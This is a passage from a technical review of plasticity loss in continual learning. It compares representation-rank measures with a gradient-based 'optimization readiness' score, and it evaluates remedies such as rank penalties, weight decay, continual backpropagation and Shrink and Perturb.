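Each of the first 98 inputs has its own direction, and the directions are equally strong, so the representation matrix has 98 singular values of 0.5. Its effective rank, 99% energy rank and threshold rank are all 98.

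The gradient for an output weight is the error times the unit's activation. This product is zero on every input, because the error is zero on the first 98 and the activation is zero on the last two. The hidden weights get no gradient either, because the output weights are zero and the units are inactive on both inputs with errors. The loss therefore stays at its initial value of 0.01 for any learning rate, batch size or number of steps.

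The network will keep outputting 0 on inputs 99 and 100 even if its output weights aren't exactly zero. Only those two inputs could change the hidden weights on positions 99 and 100, and every hidden unit outputs 0 on both, so training never changes those weights.

The same network can easily learn a different task. If the targets were 1 on input 1 and −1 on input 2, a single step of size 400 would remove the whole error. The rank is 98 for both tasks because it is computed without the targets.

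By contrast, a very wide random network can learn this task almost completely in one step. With hidden weights of about 0.14 or −0.14, its effective rank works out to about 88, because its activations are never negative and so share one strong direction. Effective rank therefore puts the two networks in the wrong order, while energy rank is 98 for both.

For a 99% chance of removing 90% of the error, the theorem requires about a million hidden units, times an unspecified constant.

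A second construction, for classification, has an effective rank of about 98.6 out of 100. Individual examples produce gradients, but these cancel exactly when averaged over all inputs, so full-batch gradient descent never improves on random guessing. The gradients may not cancel in small batches, so the theorem doesn't show that SGD would also get stuck.

Unlike these inputs, real images share pixels. Training on one image therefore changes weights that also affect the network's response to other images, and this can reactivate silent units.

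### Predicting from the gradient instead

Wang's group proposes another measure, "optimization readiness", which uses the gradient on the new task. It multiplies the strength of the gradient by its reliability:

$$\text{OR} = \underbrace{\frac{\|g\|^2}{L}}_{\text{strength}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2}}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient averaged over the whole task, $\hat g$ is the gradient on one small batch and $L$ is the current loss. Reliability is 1 if every batch gives the same gradient, and approaches zero as the differences between batch gradients become large relative to their average. For example, say $\|g\|^2$ is 4, the loss is 2 and the average squared batch gradient is 16. Then the strength is 2, the reliability is 0.25 and the readiness is 0.5. For the stuck network, the readiness is zero.

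The measure comes from a standard bound on one step of SGD. Let $\beta$ be a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. With step size $\eta$, the expected loss after one step is at most

$$L - \eta\|g\|^2 + \tfrac12\beta\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$$

The middle term is the progress from moving downhill. The last term is the possible damage from curvature and noise, which grows with the square of the step size. If the step size is the reliability divided by $2\beta$, the theorem guarantees a one-step gain of at least $\text{OR}/(4\beta)$, which is 1.25% for a readiness of 0.5 and $\beta = 10$.

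Unlike rank, this measure requires labelled examples from the new task, so it can't be used to test whether a network is ready for a future task that has no labels yet.

### Which measure orders checkpoints correctly?

The group then tested these measures on ordinary training runs. One set of networks had two hidden layers of five units and trained on 1,000 regression tasks with slowly changing inputs. Another had three hidden layers of 100 units and trained on 800 Permuted MNIST tasks, which use images of digits with shuffled pixels. The group ran each setup 20 times and saved a checkpoint every five tasks.

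They trained each checkpoint briefly on new tasks and recorded its gain after 1, 10 and 100 steps. A measure ranked a pair of checkpoints correctly if it gave the higher value to the one with the larger gain. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
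|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 89.9 |
| Effective rank | 69.8 | 70.4 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| 99% energy rank | 68.9 | 69.4 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Energy rank of the tangent kernel | 76.5 | 77.9 | – | – |
| Energy rank of the Hessian | 73.4 | 74.6 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Share of active units | 67.1 | 67.9 | 34.6 | 39.1 |

Effective rank did much better than chance on both problems. On the regression tasks it was far behind readiness, but on Permuted MNIST after 100 steps the gap was only 2.6 percentage points. It also did better there than the rank of the Hessian, which Lewandowski's group had proposed as a more consistent explanation. (For Permuted MNIST, Wang's group estimated the Hessian's rank from the gradients on 128 examples.)

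Readiness has a built-in advantage on the one-step test. For a very small step, the share of the loss removed is approximately the step size times the gradient strength. The group used a step size of 0.001, so ordering checkpoints by gradient strength is almost the same as ordering them by the share of the loss removed. The 100-step results are a fairer test, and readiness stayed ahead there too.

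Even 100 steps, with batches of four, cover only 400 examples, while each Permuted MNIST task in the original training had 10,000. As the number of steps grew, effective rank became slightly more accurate on Permuted MNIST and readiness became slightly less accurate. Nobody has tested whether effective rank would overtake readiness over a full task.

The scoring rule also penalizes some measures because it counts ties as errors. In a layer of five units, energy rank can take only a few values, so ties must be common. Ties may also be common for the share of active units, so its score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that networks with fewer active units learned better. Effective rank varies continuously and rarely ties, so its errors on the regression tasks, where it scored 70%, are mostly wrong predictions rather than ties.

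The comparison lacks a baseline that uses only the checkpoint's age. Gains rose quickly at the start of training and then gradually declined, so always choosing the earlier checkpoint might also get many pairs right. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the accuracy on Permuted MNIST comes from rank itself and how much from rank and gains both declining over the same run.

The group also measured one-step gains on shuffled pictures of clothing for the checkpoints trained on digits. Readiness ordered 97.1% of the pairs correctly, and effective rank ordered 88.9%. The squared size of the gradient alone reached 96.5%, so most of readiness's advantage over effective rank came from using the new task's labels, not from its exact formula.

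Readiness can work with very little data. On the regression tasks, it remained the most accurate measure when estimated from ten examples. On Permuted MNIST it needed more, and with a smaller sample it could be less accurate than the rank measures computed from all 10,000 validation examples. It was still the most accurate when every measure used the same amount of data.

These fully connected networks are tiny by current standards, and all the tasks were supervised, so the percentages are not yet evidence about language models or game-playing agents. Wang and colleagues list larger models and reinforcement learning as the next things to test.

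### When is rank a useful warning?

Rank is most informative when it is extremely low. Gulcehre's group saw poor scores in its ReLU networks only when the rank was severely low, and Klein and colleagues conclude from that study that a collapse to a very small value reliably identifies agents that have failed to fit their task. At a threshold rank of 1, every unit in the last layer may be dead. (The code that Gulcehre's group published returns 1 even if all the activations are zero.)

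How far rank can fall before it becomes a problem depends on the task. In Catch, a very simple game, some agents succeeded even though the rank of their last hidden layer was low. A rank of 5 is more worrying in a network that distinguishes 100 classes than in one that distinguishes two.

For less extreme values, a fall in rank is a reason to test the network if the architecture, optimiser and measured inputs have stayed the same. Comparing the ranks of a ReLU network and a tanh network, or of networks with different learning rates or penalties, can easily mislead. High rank is also poor evidence that a network can still learn, as the leaky ReLU network and the 100-input construction show.

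When labelled examples of the next task are available, the gradient on them is a better guide than rank, and training a copy of the network on them for a few hundred steps is better still. Without labels, the copy can be trained on random targets, as Lyle's group did. Training a copy takes far more computation than measuring rank, so it makes sense to use rank to decide when the training is worth running.

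## Does raising the rank restore the ability to learn?

Raising the rank of a network's representations does not reliably preserve or restore its ability to learn. Penalizing low rank has improved the scores of some game-playing agents, but on a set of continual-learning benchmarks it preserved the ability to learn only when combined with weight decay. Methods that keep introducing new random weights have worked better. They often raise the rank, but they also affect dead units and the size of the weights, so their success doesn't show that low rank was the problem.

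Most of these experiments start the treatment at the first training step, so they test prevention. Only one of the experiments below starts it after a network has deteriorated, to test whether it can reverse the damage.

### Penalising unequal singular values

Kumar and colleagues had some reason to expect that a higher rank would help their value networks. In a gridworld, they tested how well a weighted sum of the network's features could fit the exact optimal values. The fitting error rose as the threshold rank fell, and by the end of training the features couldn't predict those values at all.

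Threshold rank changes in whole-number jumps, so gradient descent can't increase it directly. The group instead penalised the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. They computed this penalty on each batch, multiplied it by 0.001 and added it to the loss. In the gridworld, the threshold rank then declined gradually and levelled off instead of collapsing. The penalty also generally raised the rank on Atari games, where its effect on the score depended on the agent. (CQL is an algorithm designed for recorded data, and Rainbow is an extended DQN.)

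| Agent | Source of experience | Median change in score | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5% of the recorded play | +74.5% | 16 of 16 |
| CQL | 5% of the recorded play | +14.1% | 11 of 16 |
| Rainbow | Its own play | +20.6% | – |
| DQN | Its own play | −11.5% | – |

An improvement on all 16 games is strong evidence that the penalty helps a DQN trained on recorded play, but the higher rank may not be the reason. To show what the penalty does, the next table compares it with a penalty on low effective rank, using the layer of near-copies described earlier, which has singular values of 1.73, 0.01 and 0.006. The table gives the slope of each penalty with respect to the largest and smallest singular values when both penalties have a weight of 1.

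| Penalty | Largest value (1.73) | Smallest value (0.006) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar's | Shrinks it, slope 3.5 | Grows it, slope 0.012 |
| Low effective rank | Shrinks it, slope 0.03 | Grows it, slope 3.4 |

Kumar's penalty therefore acts almost entirely on the strongest direction. Multiplying every activation by 0.1 divides the penalty by 100 but leaves all the rank measures unchanged. Smaller activations might help a value network by themselves, for example by keeping value estimates from growing too large. The published comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of rank.

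Kumar's group says the penalty addresses a symptom rather than the root cause. The scores are also only indirect evidence about plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues trained a leaky ReLU network with the same penalty, and it lost plasticity despite its high rank.

### Adding weight decay to the penalty

Prakash and colleagues tested a penalty on low effective rank with and without weight decay. Their method, L2-ER, applies weight decay (the L2 penalty) in the ordinary updates and stores the activations of the network's fully connected layers. At regular intervals, it computes the effective rank of each layer's stored activations and takes a separate gradient step to increase the average. For shuffled digits, the store held activations for only 100 images by default, so the measured rank could not exceed 100 in layers of 1,000 units.

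They compared the method with several others on three image benchmarks and on a simulated ant on a floor whose friction changes. One of these methods, spectral regularisation, penalises weight matrices whose largest singular value moves away from a target.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | Incremental CIFAR-100 | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
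| Rank penalty alone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Weight decay alone | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Both (L2-ER) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Layer normalisation and weight decay | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Spectral regularisation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |

The comparison is cleanest on Permuted MNIST, because the chosen settings differed only in which penalties were present. Every version used a learning rate of 0.01. Where present, weight decay had a strength of 0.001 and the rank penalty had a step size of 0.001. The rank penalty alone did not preserve plasticity. Weight decay alone preserved nearly all of it, and accuracy fell by about 1% over training. Adding the rank penalty to weight decay also raised accuracy early on, before networks normally begin to lose plasticity.

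Continual ImageNet is the only benchmark where adding the rank penalty to weight decay turned failure into success, but the evidence there is less clear. The chosen learning rate was 0.0001 for weight decay alone and 0.001 for the combination, so both the penalty and the learning rate changed. The search for weight decay alone had also included 0.001, which suggests that the rank penalty made the higher rate usable. Results varied a lot between runs, and in one run the rank penalty alone preserved plasticity. The paper's figure captions also list weight decay as a success on this benchmark, although the text calls it a failure.

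Three weaknesses of a rank penalty could explain why it fails on its own. It works through gradients, so it can't change the incoming weights of a unit that outputs zero on every stored input. It also doesn't use labels, so it may amplify a weak direction that contains only noise. And the network can lower the penalty partly by rescaling units, which changes the effective rank without adding any information.

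Prakash and colleagues give a theoretical reason for including weight decay. Adding $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss adds $2\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the positive ones need not vanish. But this extra curvature comes from the penalty, and following it shrinks the weights, which doesn't in itself reduce errors on the task. Lewandowski's group avoided this problem by measuring the curvature of the task loss alone, and still found that weight penalties tended to preserve that curvature.

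### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues developed a method that doesn't measure rank at all. Continual backpropagation trains a network in the usual way but occasionally replaces a little-used hidden unit with a new random one. It judges how much a unit is used by its utility, a running average of the size of its activation times the total size of its outgoing weights:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

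A unit with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would have a utility of 2 if these values stayed constant. If it died, its utility would fall to less than 1% of that after 500 updates. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Make an ordinary gradient update.
2. Add one to the age of every hidden unit and update its utility.
3. In each layer, count the units older than a set age, called the maturity threshold. Multiply this number by the replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
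4. If the total exceeds one, choose the mature unit with the lowest utility. Draw new incoming weights for it from the distribution used at the start of training, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. Subtract one from the total.

The new unit doesn't change the network's output at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Its incoming weights initially receive no gradient, but its outgoing weights receive one as soon as the unit is active on an input with an error. Once the outgoing weights are no longer zero, the incoming weights can learn too. The maturity threshold gives the unit time to learn before its low utility makes it a candidate for replacement.

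For CIFAR-100, the replacement rate was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so the method replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates. The run lasted about a million updates, enough for more than 5,000 replacements, or about ten times the number of units in the layer.

On this benchmark, Dohare's group found that continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity. Threshold rank stayed high, almost no units died, and final accuracy on all 100 classes was 76.1%. The method also performed best on Continual ImageNet. On the ant task with constant friction, where standard PPO collapsed, adding continual backpropagation and slight weight decay let the agent keep improving for 50 million steps. Without the weight decay, performance depended heavily on the settings.

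Prakash's group could not reproduce the success on CIFAR-100. They used a simpler training setup, and the best replacement rate in their search was ten times lower. The method may therefore need more careful tuning than the original results suggest.

Even where continual backpropagation works, it removes dead units, adds new directions and gives the replaced units small weights at the same time. It also does not specifically target diversity, because utility measures how much a unit contributes, not whether its contribution differs from those of other units. Two identical units with large outgoing weights would both have high utility.

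### Reversing a fall in rank

Joudaki and colleagues tested whether continual backpropagation could repair a network that had already deteriorated. They trained a small network on a regression problem with slowly drifting inputs, using plain SGD for the first 2.5 million samples. The rank of its representations fell and its error rose. They then switched to continual backpropagation for another 2.5 million samples, and both trends reversed. The share of duplicate units was also lower than under SGD, and the difference between the methods was larger in wider networks.

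This is the most direct evidence here that a network can regain plasticity and rank together. It does not show which caused the other, since the new units could have helped by replacing dead ones or by adding small weights that were easy to change. Joudaki's group also leaves open whether a network that has escaped from a collapsed state can learn as well as a freshly initialised one, which is how full recovery of plasticity is usually defined.

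### Shrink and Perturb

Shrink and Perturb spreads the random changes over all the weights. At each step, it shrinks every weight slightly and adds a small random number:

$$w \leftarrow (1-a)\,w - \eta g + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the amount of shrinking, $g$ is the gradient and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$. If a weight receives no gradient, its old value fades and it eventually fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt{2a}$. With $a = 0.00005$ and $s = 0.0001$, this is 0.01. Weight decay alone would shrink the weight to zero. The noise gives unused weights something like a small new random initialisation, and because it is independent for each weight, it also makes identical units differ.

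On Continual ImageNet, Shrink and Perturb preserved plasticity. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the loss of plasticity without eliminating it, and the network kept a higher threshold rank than under ordinary training. On shuffled digits, it preserved plasticity almost perfectly, even though effective rank was lower than under ordinary training.

The different measures may explain part of this discrepancy. A network could have a few strong learned directions and many weak random ones that would still be available for a new task. Such a network could have a high threshold rank and a low effective rank, as in the earlier example with one singular value of 1,000 and 511 of 1, where threshold rank is 497 and effective rank is 15.6. Nobody has checked whether the singular values under Shrink and Perturb look like this, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

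### Why does weight decay help if it lowers rank?

Galanti's group found that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of weight matrices. In Dohare's experiment on shuffled digits, weight decay also lowered the effective rank of the representations, yet it reduced the loss of plasticity. These findings are compatible if weight decay helps by some means other than raising rank.

Weight decay can help by keeping weights small, which makes them easier to change. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. The problem can be worse with Adam, because the learning rate limits the size of each step, however large the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, moving a weight from 10 to zero takes roughly 10,000 steps. Weight decay also removes what earlier tasks left behind, and it can reactivate some dead units.

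Too much weight decay also causes problems. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes units whose incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero. Each set scales the other's gradient, so both change very slowly. On the ant task, Dohare and colleagues found that weight decay alone made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. Zhao's group showed that weight decay can also draw two units so close together that SGD almost never separates them.

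Regenerative regularisation avoids some of these problems by pulling the weights towards their initial values instead of zero. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney proposed a related idea for reinforcement learning in 2022, which preserves some of a network's initial features instead of its weights. Lewandowski and colleagues loosened the constraint on the weights further with a Wasserstein penalty, which sorts a layer's current and initial weights by size before comparing them. If three weights start at 1, 2 and 3 and become 3, 1 and 2, the squared distance from initialisation is 6, but the Wasserstein penalty is zero.

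This penalty places almost no restriction on rank. The following matrices contain the same four numbers, so it treats them as identical, but the first has rank 2 and the second has rank 1:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Lewandowski's group nevertheless found that the penalty preserved plasticity on all four of their benchmarks and gave the lowest error on the two harder ones, Continual ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. Rank often fell under such penalties, so the benefit can't have depended on preventing that fall.

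Weight decay is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a fall in rank always reduces plasticity. The lower rank could still do some damage that is outweighed by the benefit of smaller weights.

### Does normalisation help or hurt?

Normalisation generally kept effective rank higher in Joudaki's experiments, but it eventually worsened the loss of plasticity in Dohare's much longer run on shuffled digits. The difference in training length may explain the disagreement.

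Other results suggest that normalisation helps only when combined with another method. Dohare's CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity despite batch normalisation, and so did a ResNet-18 that Lewandowski's group trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. With a weight penalty, the ResNet-18's error stayed only slightly above the lowest error that the unpenalised network had reached.

Normalisation and weight decay might work well together because weight decay limits the weight growth that slows learning in a normalised network. If normalisation follows a unit's weighted sum, multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by 10 leaves its output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller. Since the weights are also ten times larger, the same learning rate changes their direction about 100 times more slowly. Plain gradient steps make such weights grow, because the gradient is always at right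 angles to them. Without weight decay, a normalised network could therefore keep a diverse representation for a while and still learn more and more slowly.

This doesn't explain everything. In Prakash's experiments, layer normalisation with weight decay worked on three benchmarks but failed on Permuted MNIST, the same kind of task on which Dohare's group found normalisation harmful. The search included much stronger weight decay than the setting selected, so too little decay isn't an obvious explanation for the failure. Normalisation also can't separate units that are exact copies, because they have the same mean and variance and so remain identical after rescaling.

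### Low rank by design

Another way to test whether low rank does harm is to impose it from the start. A factorised network replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller matrices, $W = UV$. If $U$ has 20 columns and $V$ has 20 rows, the rank of $W$ cannot exceed 20 at any point in training.

*Factor Imbalance and Plasticity Loss in Low-Rank Factorized Networks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that factorised networks adapted less well to later data than ordinary fully connected ones, whether the data brought new tasks, new samples or new classes. When a control experiment froze one factor and trained only the other, the pattern of degradation changed substantially, even though the limit on rank was the same. The rank limit therefore can't explain the degradation by itself, and the paper points to the way the two factors learn together.

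The paper associates the damage with imbalance between the factors. If $U$ and $V$ are single numbers whose product should be 1, for example, they could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. For the same slope of the loss, the product changes at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The two networks compute the same function, but a learning rate that suits one may be far too high or too low for the other. A penalty on the imbalance reduced it and recovered some of the lost plasticity, with the limit on rank still in place.

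This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Freezing a factor limits more than rank, because it also fixes which combinations of inputs the layer can use or which outputs it can produce. The rank limit is also on the weights, not the activations, and ReLU can give the activations a higher rank than the weights below them.

### What would a clean test hold fixed?

The methods that preserve plasticity tend to change several possible causes together. *FIRE*, for example, reinitialises weight matrices before new data arrive so as to reduce

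$$\|W^{\top}W - I\|_F^2$$

This quantity is zero when $W$ preserves all lengths and angles. The paper proves that reducing it is linked to a higher effective rank, fewer dormant units and a smoother loss, so any of the three could explain a benefit. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of Dohare's article, likewise concludes that rank, dead units and weight size each only partly explain the loss of plasticity.

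A cleaner test would start from one trained network and make versions that differ in rank but have the same outputs, weight sizes, number of dead units and total activity. These versions and a freshly initialised network would then train on the same new task, with the same batches and optimiser settings. The gradients could not all be matched across versions, and they shouldn't be, because low rank would impair learning by changing them.

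Researchers could build such versions by borrowing from continual backpropagation, which gives new units zero outgoing weights. Adding 100 such units to a hidden layer of a worn-out network would leave its outputs unchanged. In one version, the new units would have independent random incoming weights. In another, each unit's incoming weights would be a different mixture of the same three random vectors, so the units would be distinct but span fewer directions. In the third, all 100 would be copies of one unit. The units would need rescaling so that their total activity was the same in every version. The test would also need many random draws and new tasks, because extra directions help only if they are relevant to the task.

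None of the experiments above did this. The closest is one by Prakash's group in a simplified network with fixed ReLU activity patterns, where starting with low-rank features worsened the loss of plasticity. In the proposed test, if both the mixtures and the copies learned slowly, that would suggest low rank itself is the cause. If only the copies learned slowly, the more likely cause would be that they always receive the same gradient.
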